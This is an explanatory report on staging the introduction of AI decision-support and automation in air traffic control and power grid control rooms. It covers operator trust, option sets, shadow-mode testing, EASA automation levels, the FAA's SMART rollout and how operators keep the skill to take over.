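Each extra option takes time to read and adds less than the one before. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance of finding any given option acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is acceptable is 50% with one option, 87.5% with three and 98.4% with six. Going from three to six doubles the reading but raises that chance by about 11 percentage points, and by less if the options resemble each other.

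In air traffic control, the situation also changes while the controller reads the options. The Shannon controllers took about five seconds to read one advisory. At that rate, reading ten solutions takes 50 seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 480 knots come 6.7 nautical miles nearer, and some of the solutions may no longer work. EUROCONTROL's ten controllers preferred to have CORA's support 10 or 15 minutes before a conflict, when they still had time to compare solutions.

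People under pressure tend not to compare options. In the heart attack scenario, Zhang and colleagues found that pilots mostly considered only the first airport in the table. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, nearly all of them came up with their own options. A long list may therefore work much like a single recommendation in an emergency, while adding clutter.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes fitting the number of plans to the time available. Close to real time, the forecast is fairly certain and operators have little time to think, while further ahead they have more time but the forecasts differ.

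| When the operator is planning | What the tool should help to produce |
|---|---|
| Real time, after an unexpected failure | One plan to carry out at once |
| The same day | A set of plans in stages, with further measures ready if congestion continues |
| The day before | A family of plans for each plausible forecast |

Even in real time, the operator would have some choice. In the proposal's example, the operator tells the software which region to search, gives it less than five minutes, and then picks a plan from the results. Most of the narrowing comes from these limits, which the operator sets before seeing any options. The proposal is based on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked, and nobody has tested whether showing these numbers of plans leads to better decisions.

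Experience with GridOptions suggests that time is not the only limit. Its operators plan the evening before and can wait an hour for results, but the developers decided that new strategies every day would be too much, because operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. The first version in the control room therefore used a fixed shortlist. Every evening the software calculates how each strategy on the list would perform the next day, and the developers review the list with operators perhaps once a month. This lets operators compare plans they already know, though they may miss the best plan for an unusual day.

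### Options that steer the choice

Whoever selects the options has a lot of influence over the decision. A manager who wanted to save fuel could have the tool leave out B and show A beside two solutions that each add ten miles. Most controllers would choose A, and the records would show it as their free choice.

Studies of consumer choice have found a decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option can make the option that dominates it more attractive. If controllers react the same way, showing D would push some of them from A to B, even though D has no bearing on which of the two is better. Removing dominated options prevents this but may remove one that a controller had good reason to want.

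Colour and order can steer people without anybody intending it. In the Hamburg scenario, the tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots without the hints barely mentioned the wet runways. Many of those who saw the red markings found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

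Letting operators change the list is a partial safeguard. Some of Zhang's pilots edited the criteria when their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations. One could not get the tool to recommend his choice however he changed them, which made him reconsider. Gardner and colleagues built an interface that lets operators forbid a switching measure, add one of their own or fix part of a plan, and then rerun the optimiser. An operator who suspects that a simpler plan is missing can enter it and see its trade-offs.

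## Introducing a tool in stages

Operators learn how far to trust a tool by using it, but they may not want to use one they don't yet trust. Westin and colleagues described this in their 2015 paper on the Swedish simulations as a potential paradox of the period when a tool is new. A controller who never starts using a tool is in a similar position to the one in the earlier model of trust, who gave up on a tool after one failure and never saw it succeed again.

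Some people use a tool before they trust it, to find out how good it is. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment with a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time. One group of students agreed with it in most trials, even when it was wrong, perhaps because they wanted to measure its reliability without mixing in their own mistakes. A controller can't follow bad advice with live traffic to see what happens, so a control centre has to give controllers a safer way to learn how reliable a tool is.

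### Starting close to the operator's own method

Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advisories that closely match each controller's own solutions. As controllers come to trust and use the tool, its advisories would gradually depart from their habits where a better solution exists. The researchers hope the tool would then train controllers as well as advise them.

They call this hypothetical and did not test it. MUFASA, the Swedish simulations and MAHALO all compared advisories that matched the controller's method to different degrees. None reduced the match over time, so they can't show whether trust survives when the matching stops.

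Engineers could build such a tool by adding a penalty for unfamiliar solutions to the objective function. The tool would choose the option with the lowest value of

J + λd

where J is the extra distance in miles, d measures how far the option departs from what the controller would do, and λ is the weight on familiarity. In this made-up example, engineers lower λ over several months:

| Option | Extra miles (J) | Departure (d) | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
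|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's usual turn | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A smaller turn by the same aircraft | 1.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| A turn by the other aircraft | 1.0 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The tool recommends the usual turn until λ falls to 1.2, then the smaller turn until λ falls to 0.4, and then a turn by the other aircraft. A controller who meets this conflict repeatedly will see two sudden changes, however slowly the engineers lower λ.

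The proposal also depends on how controllers generalise from experience. In the earlier model, a controller starts with 2 successes and 2 failures. If 90 familiar advisories then all work, a controller who keeps one count for the whole tool reaches a trust of 0.98. A controller who counts familiar and unfamiliar advisories separately reaches 0.98 for familiar ones but stays at 0.50 for unfamiliar ones.

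The controller who keeps separate counts will be as wary of the first unfamiliar advisory as on the first day, so the months of matching will have achieved little. The controller who keeps a single count will accept it readily, but based on evidence about a different kind of advisory. Some of that evidence carries over, because the familiar advisories showed that the tool detects conflicts correctly and sends clearances properly, but they showed much less about whether its unfamiliar solutions work.

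The centre should tell controllers what it is doing. They are responsible for the clearances they issue, and they rely partly on knowing how a tool works, which they can't know if it changes without notice. A controller who discovered the plan later might also reasonably wonder what else the designers had hidden. The tool could mark each advisory that departs from the controller's usual method and show the saving. Controllers would probably accept somewhat fewer advisories as a result, because they would look again at the marked ones, but unfamiliar advisories need that check.

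### Giving the tool more authority

A centre can also provide experience without asking anyone to rely on the tool. In shadow mode, the software runs on live data and records what it would have advised, but its output doesn't affect operations. The centre can then let controllers ask for advice, later display advice without a request, and finally let the software act unless a controller vetoes the action. Reasonable conditions for each step might be:

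| Stage | Evidence needed to begin it | What should send the tool back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The tool copes with recorded traffic, including difficult cases | Errors that engineers cannot explain |
| Advice on request | Its live predictions were accurate, and controllers who reviewed its advisories found few they could not use | Rejections that cluster around a missing rule or one kind of traffic |
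| Unprompted advice | Controllers accept good advisories and catch bad ones, including when they are busy | Controllers accept bad advisories or lose time to distractions |
| Action unless vetoed | Over a long period, overruling the tool rarely improved the result, and staff can still work without it | An unsafe action that the supervising controller missed or noticed too late |

Shadow mode is good at exposing common faults but much weaker on rare ones. If a tool gives n advisories without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. To show that fewer than one advisory in 10,000 is seriously wrong, a centre would need about 30,000 advisories without such an error. Ten sectors with 30 conflicts a day each would produce that many in 100 days, but would need 27 years to show that the rate is below one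 in a million.

In shadow mode, the centre can check directly whether an aircraft climbed as fast as the software predicted. But controllers resolve the conflicts themselves during the test, so the centre has to simulate how the tool's own solutions would have worked.

Managers should also set numerical conditions for returning to an earlier stage, and do so before they have a stake in the result. Suppose 1% of advisories are normally bad, and the centre will withdraw the tool if reviewers find five or more bad ones in a batch of 100. A tool that is still performing normally will fail this test in about one batch in 300. If the rate of bad advisories rises to 5%, each batch has a 56% chance of failing, so the centre will probably notice within two or three batches. A single error that could cause a collision should be enough to withdraw the tool.

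The step from advice to automatic action may be the hardest one for controllers to accept. *Tipping Point* (2012), a survey of controllers by Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, found that acceptance dropped once decisions moved from the controller to the automation. Similarly, none of the ten controllers who tried EUROCONTROL's CORA preferred the design that acted by itself. However, a survey records attitudes, which can differ a good deal from how controllers use a tool.

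Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, took that step after the advisory stage had gone badly. Generation and consumption have to stay in balance to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they differ, the operator activates control energy, which is extra or reduced power that suppliers offer at short notice. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes the Optimizer, a tool that predicts how much control energy the grid will need and picks the cheapest offers.

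At first the Optimizer only gave advice. The operators had been doing this work for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, which raised the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company introduced an automatic version that activates control energy itself. Operators still oversee it and regularly check the results.

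Giving the tool more authority removed one obstacle, because operators don't have to work through an automatic tool's advice. The task also suits automation because similar decisions recur all the time, predictions can soon be checked against the actual imbalance, and everyone can agree that cheaper control energy is better. These advantages are all weaker when the task is to resolve a conflict between two aircraft.

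Swissgrid's account comes from its own communications department and gives no figures for savings or errors. The teams also aimed for the highest possible usage rate, but that rate is a poor test of readiness. Interns' use of the tool can build a record of its performance, but it doesn't show that the operators trust the tool or would notice its mistakes.

### Four degrees of automation at NASA

NASA's 2012 simulation put the same small group through four stages over two weeks. According to Mercer and colleagues, the participants came from six current FAA front-line managers and one who had recently retired, and five of the seven worked as controllers. Earlier sections drew on the third and fourth stages.

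| Stage | Traffic compared with the normal level | Aircraft with data link | What the software did about conflicts | Conflicts first detected with three minutes or less to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | None | Warned of them | 8% |
| 2 | 20% more | 25%, for routine messages only | Also let controllers test a new route before issuing it | 13% |
| 3 | 50% more | 50%, including new routes | Also computed solutions on request, and suggested headings for urgent conflicts | 13% |
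| 4 | 100% more | All | Solved them itself, within set limits, unless a controller blocked it | 4% |

The third stage had the most short-notice conflicts. Mercer and colleagues think this supports the view that the stage was unusually difficult, since controllers had to deal with two kinds of aircraft and two kinds of advice. The percentages support this less clearly, because short-notice conflicts made up the same share of conflicts in the second and third stages. The third stage had more of them partly because it had more conflicts of every kind.

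The researchers raised the traffic at every stage because they expected controllers to have too little to do otherwise. This made the simulation a better test of each system under load, but it also made the systems hard to compare. Traffic, data link and the software's authority all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. To find out whether a new stage was an improvement, a centre would have to hold traffic steady while it changed the tool.

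Controllers also tended to start work on conflicts sooner as the automation increased. In the fourth stage they acted sooner than the software, which NASA had set to wait until eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. About two-thirds of the conflicts in that stage appeared earlier than this, so controllers could see them before the software would act. A controller who had forgotten the setting might mistake the delay for a failure and step in, which a countdown to the software's next action would help prevent. They might also assume that the software would act on a conflict outside its limits, and clearly marking the conflicts it will leave to the controller would help prevent that.

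In the first three stages, the controllers' own solutions to conflicts were mostly changes of altitude, but by the fourth, most were changes of route. Data link probably explains part of this shift, and Mercer and colleagues suggest that in heavy traffic, controllers may also have wanted to keep aircraft at the right altitudes for their direction. A tool trained on these controllers' habits in the first stage would have been imitating an outdated style by the last. But operators' methods can also move closer to the optimiser's without anyone planning it, if the equipment makes the optimiser's methods easier to carry out.

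### Starting with some of the flights

Each of the four NASA stages gave the software more to do for every suitably equipped aircraft. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, calls this a function-based strategy and contrasts it with a constraint-based one, which automates some flights much further than the rest. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a constraint-based strategy. It plans to let software handle simple, routine flights completely while controllers keep the complex ones.

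Splitting the work by flight is attractive because each flight has one controller, human or machine. Under the function-based strategy, the software might detect a conflict, a human controller might choose the solution, and the software might then send it, so neither may catch a mistake. Splitting by flight avoids this problem until a human's flight and the software's flight conflict.

These mixed conflicts are most common halfway through a rollout. If the software controls a proportion s of the flights, and conflicts arise between flights at random, the share of conflicts between a flight the software controls and one it doesn't is 2s(1 − s). That share is 18% when the software controls a tenth of the flights, 50% when it controls half, and 18% again when it controls nine-tenths. In NASA's third stage, half the aircraft had data link, and half the conflicts involved one aircraft with data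 link and one without.

A centre can improve on random selection by giving the software flights that are unlikely to interact with others. De Rooij ran a series of experiments on how to choose these flights, mostly with Maastricht controllers. In the first, controllers decided which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Most also rejected having the software run one sector while they ran another, and preferred to divide flights by how they interacted.

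In a later experiment, controllers rated the complexity of individual flights in real traffic. Their ratings differed in the middle of the scale, but they reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. De Rooij concludes that the choice of which flights to hand over may not need tuning to each controller. It may therefore need less personalisation than the choice of how to solve a conflict.

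In the final and most realistic experiment, controllers preferred allocating flights by interaction to a simpler rule based on traffic flows, and allocation by interaction was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also found that the software must be able to issue the same instructions as controllers and take into account the letters of agreement, the standing arrangements between neighbouring units for handing over traffic. Otherwise, it can create mixed conflicts that a controller would have avoided.

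Before extending the software to slightly more complex flights, a centre should run it on them in shadow mode. It should also check that controllers seldom have to take back flights they have already delegated, and that mixed conflicts stay rare. If controllers keep moving their own aircraft out of the software's way, the number of flights it completes overstates how much work it saves, and the centre should return some flights to the controllers.

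### Levels, rules and examinations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems into levels by how much they do and how much authority the user keeps. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two levels in detail.

| EASA level | What the AI system does | The operator's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose a decision or action | Full |
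| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the operator directs | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out decisions while the operator supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the operator stepping in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

An advisory that waits for a controller's approval is at level 1B. NASA's fourth stage would be at roughly 2B, because the software acted by itself while controllers watched and could block it. The drop in acceptance that Bekier and colleagues reported would come somewhere around the move from 1B to 2B.

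Under EU Regulation 2017/373, a company that provides air traffic services must assess the safety of a change to its "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment, before making it. The company must also specify what it will monitor to make sure the service remains safe. Moving a tool from advice to automatic action changes the controller's job even if the algorithm stays the same, so the company has to assess that step as well as the original installation.

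Westin and colleagues' approach, in which the tool gradually departs from each controller's habits, is awkward under such rules because the tool would behave differently for every controller and keep changing. A provider could more easily justify three or four fixed versions, each with its own tests. In November 2025, EASA also opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, as part of adapting the EU's AI Act to the industry.

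Project Bluebird, the British partnership behind Hawk and Falcon, has a framework for assessing whether an AI agent can control traffic competently. It tests the agent on the regulator-approved simulator curriculum used to teach and test trainee controllers, and expert instructors help judge the agent's performance. This is a harder and more relevant test than counting losses of separation, because an agent can keep every aircraft apart and still issue far too many instructions, which is the sort of fault that made controllers distrust Hawk.

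Controllers can also interpret the framework's evidence easily, because they have taken the same kind of test. But examiners designed the test for people. A trainee who can handle the exercises probably also has the common sense to handle an odd radio message, whereas software may do well in every exercise and fail on something no human trainee would get wrong. Passing could justify a trial in shadow mode, but it would not by itself justify letting an agent control live traffic under an instructor's supervision, which is a trainee's next step.

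Procter and Rouncefield explain that British controllers also have to qualify for each sector they work, because each has its own traffic. A similar requirement for software would mean collecting new evidence at every site.

### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA has staged the rollout of its planning software, SMART, by time horizon and by site. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

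It makes sense to use a tool first for decisions made far ahead, because staff have time to correct mistakes and most mistakes would cause only a delay or a detour. But success there is weak evidence that the tool is ready for decisions at shorter notice. Software that is good at predicting whether a sector will be crowded at four o'clock may be unable to predict how fast a particular aircraft will climb. A tool that moves to shorter notice should go through shadow mode again, and controllers should show that they can check its advice in the time available. If its plans regularly arrive too late to check, or only move the congestion to another sector, it should go back to planning further ahead.

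SMART was rolled out to sites quickly. The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026 and put SMART into use around Washington on 21 September. The week before, the transportation secretary had promised "a slow roll into the airspace", speaking about AI in air traffic control generally (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). By 12 November, SMART covered all 22 en-route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

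According to FAA results reported in BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the 50 days between 21 September and the start of the national expansion on 10 November, an average of fewer than four a day. Each rerouted flight saved an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. FAA specialists in Washington check the software's recommendations before they reach the control facilities, and local controllers may refuse them.

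These savings are a reason to continue, but 180 flights are too few to rule out fairly common problems. If one reroute in 100 caused trouble in another sector, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing no trouble in 180 flights. The specialists' checks make a bad reroute less likely to reach an aircraft, so the flights are also weaker evidence of how well the software works alone. How many recommendations the specialists refused, and why, would be more useful for deciding whether to expand.

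The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or introduction, according to BigGo Finance, although the union's president, Nick Daniels, had backed the wider overhaul of air traffic control in April. In an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), he said better technology would take over routine work and leave controllers freer for critical tasks.

Members of Congress raised similar concerns. In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. The claim about staff is second-hand, and the fact that the members hadn't seen test reports doesn't prove that the FAA skipped the tests. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats were still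 asking about testing, training and oversight two weeks after the national expansion.

Alaska Airlines had a slower start with Flyways, a related tool from the same company. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that the airline began using it in 2021, after working closely with the developers. The tool suggests routes to dispatchers, who plan and follow flights, and they were also sceptical. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, said it took a while to convince them that the tool would not "run rogue", but that they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results.

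Peyton speaks for management, and Rose does not quote a dispatcher. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a dispatcher who chooses a shorter route can see the fuel and time it saves. A controller who accepts a reroute from SMART mostly sees the extra coordination, while the airline gets the saving. If the FAA wants controllers to learn from experience with the tool, it will have to send them the results of the reroutes, including those that went badly.

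Results from Washington also can't show how the tool will perform at every other centre. Before adding a site, the FAA could look at local controllers' refusals, the work that reroutes create in neighbouring sectors, and whether the new site has traffic or weather that the software has not handled before. If problems appear at one site, the FAA can withdraw the tool there and keep it elsewhere, but if they come from a fault in the shared software, every site has to stop using the tool.

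### What a slow rollout costs

Testing a good tool delays its full benefits. Suppose full use would be worth 1 unit a month, and there is a 5% chance that the tool has a hidden fault, which would cause a loss of 100 units if it were discovered only after the rollout. A month of trials has a 50% chance of revealing the fault if there is one.

The first month of trials saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units on average, more than the 1 unit of delayed benefit. If it reveals nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.6% and the second month is worth 1.3 units. The third would be worth only 0.65, so the centre should go ahead after two. With a possible loss of 1,000 units, it should run trials for five months. Trials that repeat the same easy traffic have even less value, because they are less likely to reveal a fault that went undetected in earlier months.

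Long rollouts can also make acceptance habitual. A controller who has approved hundreds of good advisories has little reason to examine the next one closely, and by then the centre may be about to give the tool more authority. In an opening quotation in de Rooij's thesis, Hancock warns that people who seldom have to respond "will rarely respond when required." Making advisories match the controller's own method less closely would add to the danger, since the least familiar ones would arrive when controllers were checking least carefully.

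A high acceptance rate at the end of a stage may mean that controllers trust the tool for good reasons, or that they have stopped checking its advice. The centre can find out by putting a few wrong advisories into simulator sessions and comparing the share that controllers catch with the share they caught at the start of the stage. Controllers will be more alert in a simulator than at work, so the test will overstate how many wrong advisories they normally catch. A fall in the detection rate would still be a clear reason to delay the next step.

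### Keeping the ability to take over

Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways a controller might work with an AI agent. The agent may recommend actions while the controller runs the sector, or the agent may run the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes when necessary. They cite several studies warning that controllers in the supervising role could lose skills they no longer use regularly.

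In Britain, air traffic controllers must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to keep their qualification for a sector. Under this rule, an hour at the desk counts as an hour of practice. But if an agent solved nine out of ten conflicts, a controller supervising it for 14 hours would solve only about as many as in 1.4 hours of ordinary work. A regulator could keep the 14-hour minimum but count only the time when the controller was making the decisions.

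Advice leaves more of the work with controllers, but it can also erode their skill. Controllers who usually pick from ready-made solutions practise judging solutions more than finding them. They could work without the tool for part of each shift or, when traffic is light, choose a solution before seeing the advisory. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, continuing hands-on controlling, and training controllers in an agent's methods and limits.

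Under Maastricht's plan, controllers still handle the difficult flights, so they keep practising on those. The plan may be harder on trainees, who would lose the simple flights people usually start with, and on experienced controllers, who would have to take back all the routine traffic at once if the software failed.

Lost skill also makes the rollout harder to reverse. A centre can return a tool to the advisory stage only while its controllers can run the sector themselves, and traffic can grow beyond what they can handle even if they have lost no skill. The alert threshold for a sector was 18 aircraft in NASA's first stage and 36 in the fourth. To be able to switch the software off, a centre has to limit traffic to what its controllers have recently shown they can handle by hand, or be able to reduce traffic quickly when the software fails.
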